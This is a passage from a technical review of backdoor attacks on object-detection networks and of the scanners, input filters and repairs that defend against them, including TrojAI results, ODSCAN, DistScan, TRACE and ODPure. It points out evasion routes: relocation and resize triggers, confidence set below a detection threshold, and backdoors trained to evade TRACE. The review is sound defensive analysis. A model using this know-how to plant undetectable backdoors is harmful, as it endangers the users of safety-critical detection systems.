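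DistScan's tests include no attack that moves a box, and there is reason to doubt that DistScan would detect one. To plant a relocation backdoor by poisoning, an attacker moves a car's box in the training data but keeps the label "car". The data contains as many cars as before, so the network has no obvious reason to predict cars more or less often. A misclassification backdoor, by contrast, takes examples from one class and adds them to another.

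A full-width relocation might still leave a small trace. The network learns that the background beside a car can sometimes be a car, so on clean images it may give a few extra boxes there a weak "car" score. Some of these would count at a threshold as low as 0.0005. In the three-class example, suppose the backdoor adds 5% more car boxes to the clean detector's predictions, raising them from 5,800 to 6,090. The proportions become 59.2% cars, 30.1% people and 10.7% bicycles, and the divergence falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The backdoored detector would then look less suspicious than the clean one, because the clean one happened to predict slightly too few cars.

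A shift of a quarter of the box's width would be even harder to find, because it may change only the offsets, which DistScan does not use. MIA would probably miss the shift too, because MIA compares class scores and both stages would still detect an object.

Of these methods, only weight analysis could detect such a shift directly, because the weights it examines include those that produce the offsets. It would probably need to learn from reference detectors with similar backdoors, but TrojAI has only full-size relocations. The published scores for weight analysis also combine all four effects.

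## How far to trust a scanner's reported accuracy

Most accuracy figures for scanners come from the scanners' own developers, who usually also chose or trained the test models. For object detectors, the main exceptions are TrojAI's tenth and thirteenth rounds. NIST trained the models for both rounds and ran each team's scanner on models the team had never seen.

### How the two TrojAI rounds worked

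Each round had three sets of models. Teams could download the training set, which came with the answers, and use it to build and tune a scanner. They then sent the scanner to NIST, which ran it without an internet connection on a hidden test set. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models directly would have let people solve hard cases by hand.

Teams could submit a new version of their scanner about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could gradually fit it to the hidden models. NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this.

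| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs | synthetic traffic signs, DOTA aerial photographs |
| Architectures | SSD, Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR (traffic signs only) |
| Effects | misclassification, disappearance | misclassification, disappearance, appearance, relocation |
| Models: training, test, holdout | 144, 144, 144 | 121, 185, 180 |
| Time limit per model | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

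About half of the models had a backdoor. The thirteenth round opened in March 2023. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, announced that the round's detectors would have more spare capacity than the earlier COCO models. NIST wanted to know whether the extra capacity makes backdoors harder to find, and how well scanners work across different kinds of images.

Sources disagree about the size of the thirteenth round. NIST lists 128 training, 192 test and 192 holdout models. Cheng and colleagues write that teams received 185 training models, 96 clean and 89 backdoored. The table uses the later count by Reese and colleagues, which puts 185 models in the test set, so Cheng and colleagues seem to have mistaken the test set's size for the training set's. Their main results cover 121 models from this round, which matches the training set.

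NIST's figures of 128 and 192 models are probably the planned totals. If half the models in each set were clean, there would be 64 and 96 clean models, which matches the counts from Cheng and colleagues. Only backdoored models are therefore missing, seven from each set. Reese and colleagues mention that some models failed the accuracy criteria for release, which may explain the gap.

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) lists 144 training models for the tenth round. Cheng and colleagues give the number as 128 in one place, but their results cover 144.

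### The leaderboards

The leaderboards used two main measures, cross-entropy and ROC-AUC. For cross-entropy, the scanner gives each model a probability p of having a backdoor. The penalty is −log p if the model has one and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the score is the average penalty over all models. Lower is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes get large penalties, such as 4.6 for answering 0.99 on a clean model. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its primary measure. ROC-AUC depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

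Cheng and colleagues report these scores on the hidden test sets.

| Round | Cross-entropy, ODSCAN | Cross-entropy, best other entry | ROC-AUC, ODSCAN | ROC-AUC, best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.168 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| 13 | 0.283 | 0.585 | 0.926 | 0.763 |

The difference in ROC-AUC in the tenth round is too small to mean much. With 72 backdoored models, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes ROC-AUC by 1/72, or 0.014, more than the gap of 0.012. In the thirteenth round, at least 15 of the 89 backdoored models would have to move that far to produce the gap of 0.163. The best other entry's cross-entropy was also not far below 0.69, the score of a scanner that always outputs 0.5. ODSCAN was the only entry to meet that round's cross-entropy goal of 0.34.

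Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner of the tenth round combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on known models. They argue that such a classifier could easily learn common patterns because the tenth round's models were similar, and that the method did much worse on the more varied thirteenth round, scoring 0.763, down from 0.963.

This is a conjecture, and part of it looks doubtful. The two scores are the best by any other participant in each round, so they may belong to different methods. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues describe 0.763 as the best result for trigger inversion apart from their own, and 0.694 as the best for weight analysis. Weight analysis alone could explain the first winning score, since the logistic regression by Huster and colleagues also reached 0.96. But that regression was close to chance in the thirteenth round.

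NIST's *Results* warns that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a scanner's general quality. The main results table shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, which favours teams that submitted many versions.

### Where the threshold came from

A scanner's accuracy looks better than it is if its threshold was chosen using the same models on which the accuracy was measured. This affects ODSCAN's reported accuracy of 94.7%. It was measured on 265 models, which equals the total in the two training sets (144 and 121), and the thresholds were also chosen using TrojAI's training models.

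The hidden test sets provide a partial check. ODSCAN gives a yes-or-no answer, and for such a scanner

```
ROC-AUC = (share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models cleared) / 2
```

On the thirteenth round's training set, ODSCAN caught 53 of 57 backdoored models and cleared 58 of 64 clean ones, for a score of 0.918. It scored 0.926 on the hidden set. In the tenth round, it scored 0.972 on the training set and 0.951 on the hidden set. If the leaderboard version also gave yes-or-no answers, its thresholds worked well on new models. But the hidden models used the same datasets and architectures as the training models, so these scores don't show that the thresholds would suit other detectors.

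Wang and colleagues set the threshold for DistScan and each scanner they compare it with to whatever value gives the highest accuracy on the models under test. This treats the scanners equally, but a buyer with one unknown detector can't set a threshold this way. The best threshold also depends on the attack. On the same 18 clean Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, MIA has a false alarm rate of 0% in the test with Blinding and 67% in the test with GMA.

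Choosing the threshold after the results are known can inflate a scanner's accuracy. If a scanner gave random scores to 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, the numbers in each of DistScan's main settings, its accuracy at the best threshold would average 59% and would reach 67% or more about one time in seven. The effect on DistScan is probably small, because its ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was at least 0.91 in all 12 settings. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate test in which they chose the threshold from clean models only. That is closer to what a buyer could do, so accuracy figures from such tests are the ones to look for.

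NIST made the test sets for the tenth and thirteenth rounds public on the same day in September 2025. Newer papers need an extra check, because anyone who has built a scanner since then could have tuned it on those models.

#### Attackers can aim below a threshold

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN against backdoors that deliberately give the target class a low confidence. They trained SSD models with target confidences of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51. In each case, ODSCAN reconstructed a trigger with an attack success rate of 100%, and they conclude that it is robust to this attack.

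Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. For the last three models, the reconstructed triggers produced average confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. ODSCAN's final test requires at least 0.8, so with the published thresholds the scanner would report all three models as clean. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also flag more clean detectors, because natural patches produced an average confidence of about 0.8 on clean detectors.

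### Which models and attacks the test covered

A perfect score on a few models is weak evidence. If a scanner's true catch rate is c, it catches n backdoored models in a row with probability cⁿ. The table gives the c at which this probability is 5%. A scanner with a somewhat higher true rate could easily get a perfect score.

| Result without a miss | Catch rate that gives this result 5% of the time |
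|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (Django, SSD on aerial photographs) | 47% |
| 10 of 10 (ODSCAN, GMA on SSD) | 74% |
| 15 of 15 (ODSCAN, relocation) | 82% |
| 36 of 36 (ODSCAN, Faster R-CNN on COCO) | 92% |
| 59 of 59 (hypothetical) | 95% |

The number of models for each attack matters more than the total. Only about 31 of ODSCAN's 265 models had appearance or relocation backdoors.

A scanner may also score well because the test uses the kinds of attack it looks for. Many TrojAI triggers are the compact patches that ODSCAN looks for, but ODSCAN flagged nothing in Wang and colleagues' tests with scene-level attacks. Before relying on an accuracy figure, a buyer should compare the scanner's assumptions with the attacks in the test and check whether the test included relocation attacks, which DistScan's did not.

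Three other differences between test models and a buyer's detector could matter.

- **Strength of the backdoor.** Cheng and colleagues say that TrojAI's backdoors had an ASR above 90%. Reese and colleagues list 1,119 leftover detectors from the thirteenth round, which either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. A backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous, but these tests say little about it.
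- **Accuracy of the detector.** Reese and colleagues found that scanners often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors, so TrojAI's evaluators aimed for very accurate models. Cheng and colleagues put their mAP above 0.9 on the clean validation images. A less accurate detector might cause more false alarms. The closest evidence is ODSCAN's accuracy of 95% on 20 KITTI models with an average mAP of 0.693.
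- **Source of the clean images.** Each TrojAI model came with example images from its own training data. A buyer may have to use photographs from elsewhere, and the leaderboard scores don't show how much worse a scanner does with them.

### What a positive result means

About half of the models in these tests had backdoors, probably a far higher share than on a public model hub. Suppose that 1 detector in 100 has a backdoor and a buyer scans 10,000 of them with ODSCAN. At the overall rates Cheng and colleagues report, the scanner would catch 95.35% of the backdoored models and flag 5.88% of the clean ones.

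| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 582 | 9,318 | 9,900 |
| Total | 677 | 9,323 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 677 flagged detectors, or 14%, have a backdoor. A scanner that called every detector clean would be right 99% of the time, compared with 94% for ODSCAN, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when backdoors are rare.

The same calculation is easier with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by a fixed number, whatever they were before:

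```
odds after = odds before × (0.9535 / 0.0588) ≈ odds before × 16
```

A clean result multiplies them by 0.0465 / 0.9412, or about 1/20.

| Share of detectors with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor if flagged | Chance of a backdoor if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | about 1 in 21 |

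The starting share is a guess, so a buyer should try several values. It should be higher for a detector from an anonymous account than for one from a supplier who can document how it was trained.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. ODSCAN flagged 8 of 136 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 11%. If 1 detector in 100 is backdoored, the chance that a flagged one has a backdoor could then be anywhere from 8% to 24%. The results also differ by round. ODSCAN flagged 2 of 72 clean models from the tenth round and 6 of 64 from the thirteenth. Using each round's own rates, the 14% becomes 26% for the tenth and 9% for the thirteenth.

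### What a clean result means

In the example above, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. This assumes that the backdoors a buyer might meet are like those in TrojAI, so that the scanner catches 95% of them.

Suppose instead that half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't recognise, and that it flags detectors with those backdoors no more often than clean ones. Its overall catch rate is then about 51%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 1 in 190. Even if a tenth of backdoors are of this kind, the chance is still about 1 in 690. Improving the scanner on the backdoors it can recognise would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from those it can't.

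An attacker who has read the ODSCAN paper would presumably choose one of those. A clean result is therefore better evidence against a careless or old-fashioned backdoor than against one built to avoid this scanner. It also doesn't show whether the detector is accurate or can resist adversarial patches.

Clean results from two scanners are more informative if the scanners miss different kinds of backdoors. Scanning with both ODSCAN and Django adds less assurance than it seems to, since both search for a compact patch and a specific pair of classes.

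### Cases without a test

The tests by TrojAI, Cheng and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues leave several kinds of backdoor uncovered.

- **Short relocations.** TrojAI's relocations are all full-size moves, unlike the smaller offset in *Phantom*.
- **Resized boxes.** None of the tests includes a trigger that shrinks or enlarges a box around the same centre.
- **Relocation in everyday photographs.** All of ODSCAN's relocation models come from the thirteenth round, so they cover traffic signs and aerial images but not COCO. None of them is a YOLO model.
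- **Arrangements of objects.** ODSCAN did well when the trigger was two objects in the same image. The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues needs a particular relation between them, and nobody seems to have tried a scanner on it.

Backdoors that resize boxes deserve more attention than they get. If a box shrinks to 75% of its width and height around the same centre, its IoU with the original is 0.75², or 0.56, so a standard evaluation still counts it as correct. But a system that estimates distance from box height would place a car at 40 metres when it is at 30. The label doesn't change, so ODSCAN may have no class change to find, and DistScan ignores box size.

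A basic test would need few models. If a scanner caught 29 out of 29 detectors whose backdoors resize boxes, that would be reasonable evidence that it catches at least 90% of such detectors, though the evaluator would also need clean detectors to measure false alarms. By comparison, TrojAI's evaluators trained 19,264 models over the whole programme.

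## What to do with a detector that may be backdoored

A buyer who distrusts a detector, because a scanner flagged it or because its source is doubtful, has four options.

| Option | What it needs | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the detector | a replacement from a more trustworthy source | whenever such a replacement exists |
| Filter its inputs | the predictions, and dozens of extra runs per image | the system can wait briefly and respond safely to a suspicious image |
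| Clean its inputs | the predictions, and a graphics card to restore images | offline work, where a few seconds per image don't matter |
| Repair the detector | the weights, and some correctly annotated images | there is no replacement and the buyer can accept some remaining risk |

Rejecting a flagged detector is usually the best choice. If backdoors are rare, most flagged detectors are clean, but rejecting a clean one only means paying for a replacement. A second model from the same supplier is a poor replacement, since it may have the same backdoor.

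A buyer who keeps the detector can use any patch the scanner reconstructed to test the other three options. If the patch still works after a repair, the repair has failed. If it stops working, that is weaker evidence that the repair succeeded, because the attacker's real trigger may be stronger than the reconstructed one.

### Filtering inputs with TRACE

TRACE, the input filter that Zhang et al. presented at CVPR 2025, needs only the predicted boxes and their confidences, so it also works when the detector is an online service.

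Changing the background can help reveal a false object created by a trigger, because the detector's confidence in it varies less than its confidence in a real object. Detectors partly learn real objects from their surroundings. For example, about 90% of the balls in COCO are on sports fields, according to the *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”* (2025). Attackers paste a trigger into many different scenes, so the network learns to recognise it without help from the background. When Zhang et al. blended 50 other backgrounds into an image at 15% opacity, the confidence of a false "person" on a trigger had a variance of only 0.008.

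The second observation concerns triggers that erase objects. These leave no box to test, so TRACE adds a stop sign, which detectors recognise almost anywhere in a clean image. Zhang et al. moved the sign across an image with a disappearance trigger at the centre. The detector's confidence in the sign was high near the edges, dropped close to the trigger and recovered once the sign covered the trigger. Covering the trigger can also bring back objects that it had erased.

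Real stop signs have steady confidences too, so the first test could mistake them for triggers. TRACE therefore leaves out objects that closely resemble a reference photograph of their class. The score for an image x is

```
Trace(x) = σ(V_F) − σ(V_B),     σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

TRACE calculates the variance in each remaining object's confidence across the backgrounds, and V_B is the lowest of these variances. V_F measures how much the results vary with the position of the added stop sign, counting both jumps in the sign's confidence and newly detected objects. A low V_B or a high V_F is suspicious, and TRACE flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

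The background test can change the score only slightly. A confidence between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so σ(V_B) always lies between 0.5 and 0.562. Lowering the variance from 0.05 for a real object to 0.008 for a trigger raises the score by about 0.01, so the user has to set the threshold precisely. Without information for choosing a threshold, Zhang et al. use 0, which flags an image whenever V_F is larger than V_B.

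The tests covered seven attacks on three detectors. Here ROC-AUC is the probability that a triggered image scores higher than a clean one, so it can't be compared with the figures for scanners, which rank whole models. The table gives results on COCO. Detector Cleanse is an earlier filter from the *BadDet* paper.

| Detector | TRACE, average | TRACE, trigger made of two ordinary objects | Detector Cleanse, average |
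|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.657 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.750 | 0.633 |
| DETR | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.635 |

TRACE is clearly better than the older filter, but it may still raise too many false alarms for continuous use. At 30 frames per second, even a filter that flagged 1% of clean images would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of added stop signs, so each image needs about 80 extra runs of the detector. YOLOv5 takes 5.1 milliseconds per image on an RTX 4090, so those runs would take roughly 0.4 seconds if they happened one after another. That delay would be acceptable at a gate that photographs one vehicle at a time, but not in a moving car.

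Zhang et al. also trained backdoors to evade TRACE, and their results look less reassuring to me than their description of "sustained robustness" suggests.

With the strongest evasive training, TRACE's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, not far above chance, while the backdoors still worked in 58% to 73% of cases. An attacker who needs only one success in several attempts might accept that success rate in exchange for being harder to detect.

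None of the seven attacks relocates a box. An attack that moves a box by its full width removes one box and adds another, so either test might catch it. A backdoor that shifts a box slightly without changing its confidence would probably go undetected, because TRACE doesn't measure how far boxes move.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, note that defences of this kind generally provide protection but add delay and false alarms. A filter that rejects an image also leaves the system without a usable one. An attacker who can no longer hide a pedestrian may still be able to make a car discard its camera images by showing the trigger.

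### Cleaning inputs with ODPure

ODPure tries to recover correct predictions from a triggered image instead of discarding it. It also treats the detector as a black box. *ODPure* describes three steps:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model, a generative network that fills in plausible detail.
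3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and keep the boxes on which enough of them agree.

The method relies on triggers reacting unevenly to different types of image corruption. In one test, blurring reduced a disappearance trigger's success rate to 34.5%, while contrast changes hardly affected it. Detection of real objects declined more evenly across the corruptions. This doesn't contradict TRACE's first observation, because blending in a faint background leaves the trigger's pattern mostly intact, while a strong blur disrupts it.

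#### Reconciling the boxes

The same car will have a slightly different box in each copy. ODPure sorts the boxes by class and calculates a distance between every two boxes of the same class:

```
D = (1 − IoU) + √( (Δx² + Δy²) / 2 )
```

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical differences between the box centres, as fractions of the image's width and height. Two boxes count as neighbours if D is at most 0.5. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups boxes where at least 10 lie close together and discards isolated ones. ODPure reports the box with the highest confidence from each group.

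For a box 100 pixels wide in an image 640 pixels wide, sideways shifts have these effects:

| Shift | 1 − IoU | Centre term | D | Neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | yes |
| 25 pixels | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 | yes |
| 100 pixels | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 | no |

A false object has to appear in roughly 10 of the 45 copies to be kept, and an erased object has to reappear in about as many to be restored. Because each class has its own groups, an object can keep both its true label and a false one if each appears often enough.

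*ODPure* reports no tests of relocation, and the table suggests a problem with small shifts. Boxes shifted by a quarter of their width are grouped with correct ones. If the trigger survives in one copy and the shifted box there has the highest confidence, ODPure outputs that box, even if the boxes in the other 44 copies are correct. Using the group's median position might be safer, but it would need testing.

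#### Accuracy and time

The results below are for COCO, with a chessboard pattern as the trigger and mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Attack and detector | mAP, clean images | mAP, triggered | mAP, triggered and cleaned | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | 52.8% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 94.6% | 1.5% |
| Misclassification, Faster R-CNN | 49.7% | 6.3% | 47.0% | 91.9% | 16.3% |
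| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 54.1% | 99.9% | 25.4% |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 50.9% | 50.3% | 51.4% | 81.7% | 28.0% |
| Appearance, YOLOv5 | 53.0% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Appearance, Faster R-CNN | 48.9% | 49.1% | 49.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

In these tests, ODPure removes all false objects but leaves about a quarter of disappearances uncorrected. Across COCO and PASCAL VOC, mAP on triggered images after cleaning ranges from 2.7 points below to 4.7 points above mAP on untreated clean images. The gains may come from sharper images and from combining many predictions. Because the cleaned images all contained triggers, these results only indirectly measure how much ODPure harms detection on clean images.

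Without the restoration step, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 still succeeds in 94.5% of cases on COCO. But restoration is slow. It accounts for nearly all of the 15 seconds that ODPure takes per image on an RTX 3090, so a thousand images would take more than four hours. Using only the most effective blur gives an attack success rate of 30.0% on COCO, not much worse than the full method's 25.4%, and should be far faster. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which corruption will work best.

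ODPure is less effective when the trigger is a plain white patch. The attack success rate after cleaning is between 24% and 73%, depending on the attack, dataset and detector. The paper describes this as a reduction of over 60%, but the largest relative reduction in its table is about 56%. Since a white patch is easier to make than a chessboard, ODPure seems better suited to recovering useful predictions from suspicious images than to guaranteeing safety.

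### Repairing the detector by adversarial fine-tuning

Filtering and cleaning leave the backdoor in the model, so the user has to keep running them. A repair changes the weights once. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), from the BadDet+ team, adapts a repair method from image classifiers. Unlike MIA's repair step, the adapted method isn't limited to two-stage detectors.

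The method alternates between two steps. The first step picks an object in a clean image and searches for a small change to the pixels inside its box that makes the detector mislabel or miss the object. This change stands in for the unknown trigger, on the theory that it exploits some of the same weaknesses. The second step adjusts the detector's weights so that it recognises the object despite the change.

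The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor relabels objects or erases them, so the search covers both goals and gives more weight to whichever is closer to success. It uses objects that the detector already recognises correctly, to avoid wasting effort on ordinary errors.

#### Why the ordinary loss is too diffuse

The usual detection loss adds up errors from all candidate boxes, most of which have nothing to do with the altered object. Their gradients can outweigh that object's gradient. If the gradient from the other boxes is nine times as long as the altered object's and perpendicular to it, the combined gradient points about 84° away from the direction that would repair the object.

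The repair method adds a loss that covers only the candidate boxes that the detector's training rule matches to the altered object. For each of them, let s_true be the score of the correct class, s_other the highest score of any other class, and τ the detection threshold:

```
L_repair = softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_other − τ)

softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t)

total = L(x) + L(x') + λ · average of L_repair over the matched boxes
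```

L is the ordinary loss, x is the clean image and x' is the altered one. The first part of L_repair pushes the correct class's score above the threshold, and the second pushes all other classes' scores below it. Without the second part, the detector could learn to report "car" again while still reporting "bus" for the same object.

With τ = 0.5, a car that scores 0.1 as "car" and 0.9 as "bus" has a repair loss of 1.83. If the scores are swapped, the loss falls to 1.03. A car that the detector misses, with scores of 0.1 as "car" and 0.05 as "bus", has a loss of 1.41, and nearly all of the excess comes from the first part.

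#### Results before and after repair

The tests cover FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, with backdoors from BadDet and BadDet+. In the team's earlier tests, these backdoors nearly always worked with digital triggers. The table gives medians after repair, using 500 clean images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for MTSD, a traffic-sign dataset. A good repair leaves a low attack success rate (ASR) and a high true detection rate (TDR).

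| Repair | ASR, VOC | TDR, VOC | ASR, MTSD | TDR, MTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 94.5% | 15.6% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16.3% | 67.6% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

Existing repair methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, barely help on VOC. The new method cuts the attack success rate sharply, but on VOC it restores the correct label on only about two thirds of triggered objects. It also lowers clean mAP by up to 10% of its original value, so a detector with an mAP of 80% might end up at about 72%.

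The concentrated loss helps mainly against misclassification attacks, lowering their median ASR from 64.9% to 12.6% on VOC and from 23.9% to 1.4% on MTSD. For disappearance attacks, the ASR barely changes on VOC, from 36.4% to 37.9%, and rises on MTSD, from 13.8% to 25.1%. The full method is still the safer choice when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

The method needs few images. With a quarter of the full set, its overall median attack success rate rises to 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on MTSD, still well below the best existing method's rate with the full set.

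The tests exclude appearance attacks and include no relocations. The search for altered images measures only changes in class scores, and L_repair leaves out box positions, so there is little reason to expect the method to remove a backdoor that moves boxes. An obvious change to try is including position errors in both steps.

### Complete removal is still unsolved

To compare repairs, TrojAI used a measure called fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

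```
fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before
           × (accuracy after / accuracy before)
```

TrojAI defined this score for classifiers, but mAP can replace accuracy for detectors. For YOLOv5 on COCO, ODPure scores 0.97 against misclassification with the chessboard trigger, 0.75 against disappearance with the same trigger, and 0.29 against misclassification with the white patch. A good score on one trigger is therefore weak evidence about others. A buyer needs the score for the attacker's trigger, but can't calculate it without having that trigger.

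Reese and colleagues describe a repair for street-sign classifiers with a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simple weight pruning. The repair method learned from 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection that a buyer with a single detector won't have.

Researchers recommend combining defences: checks on where a model came from, filters while it is in use, and continued monitoring for odd behaviour. A filter that needs little computing power could set suspicious images aside for a slower repair to use later. The researchers conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.
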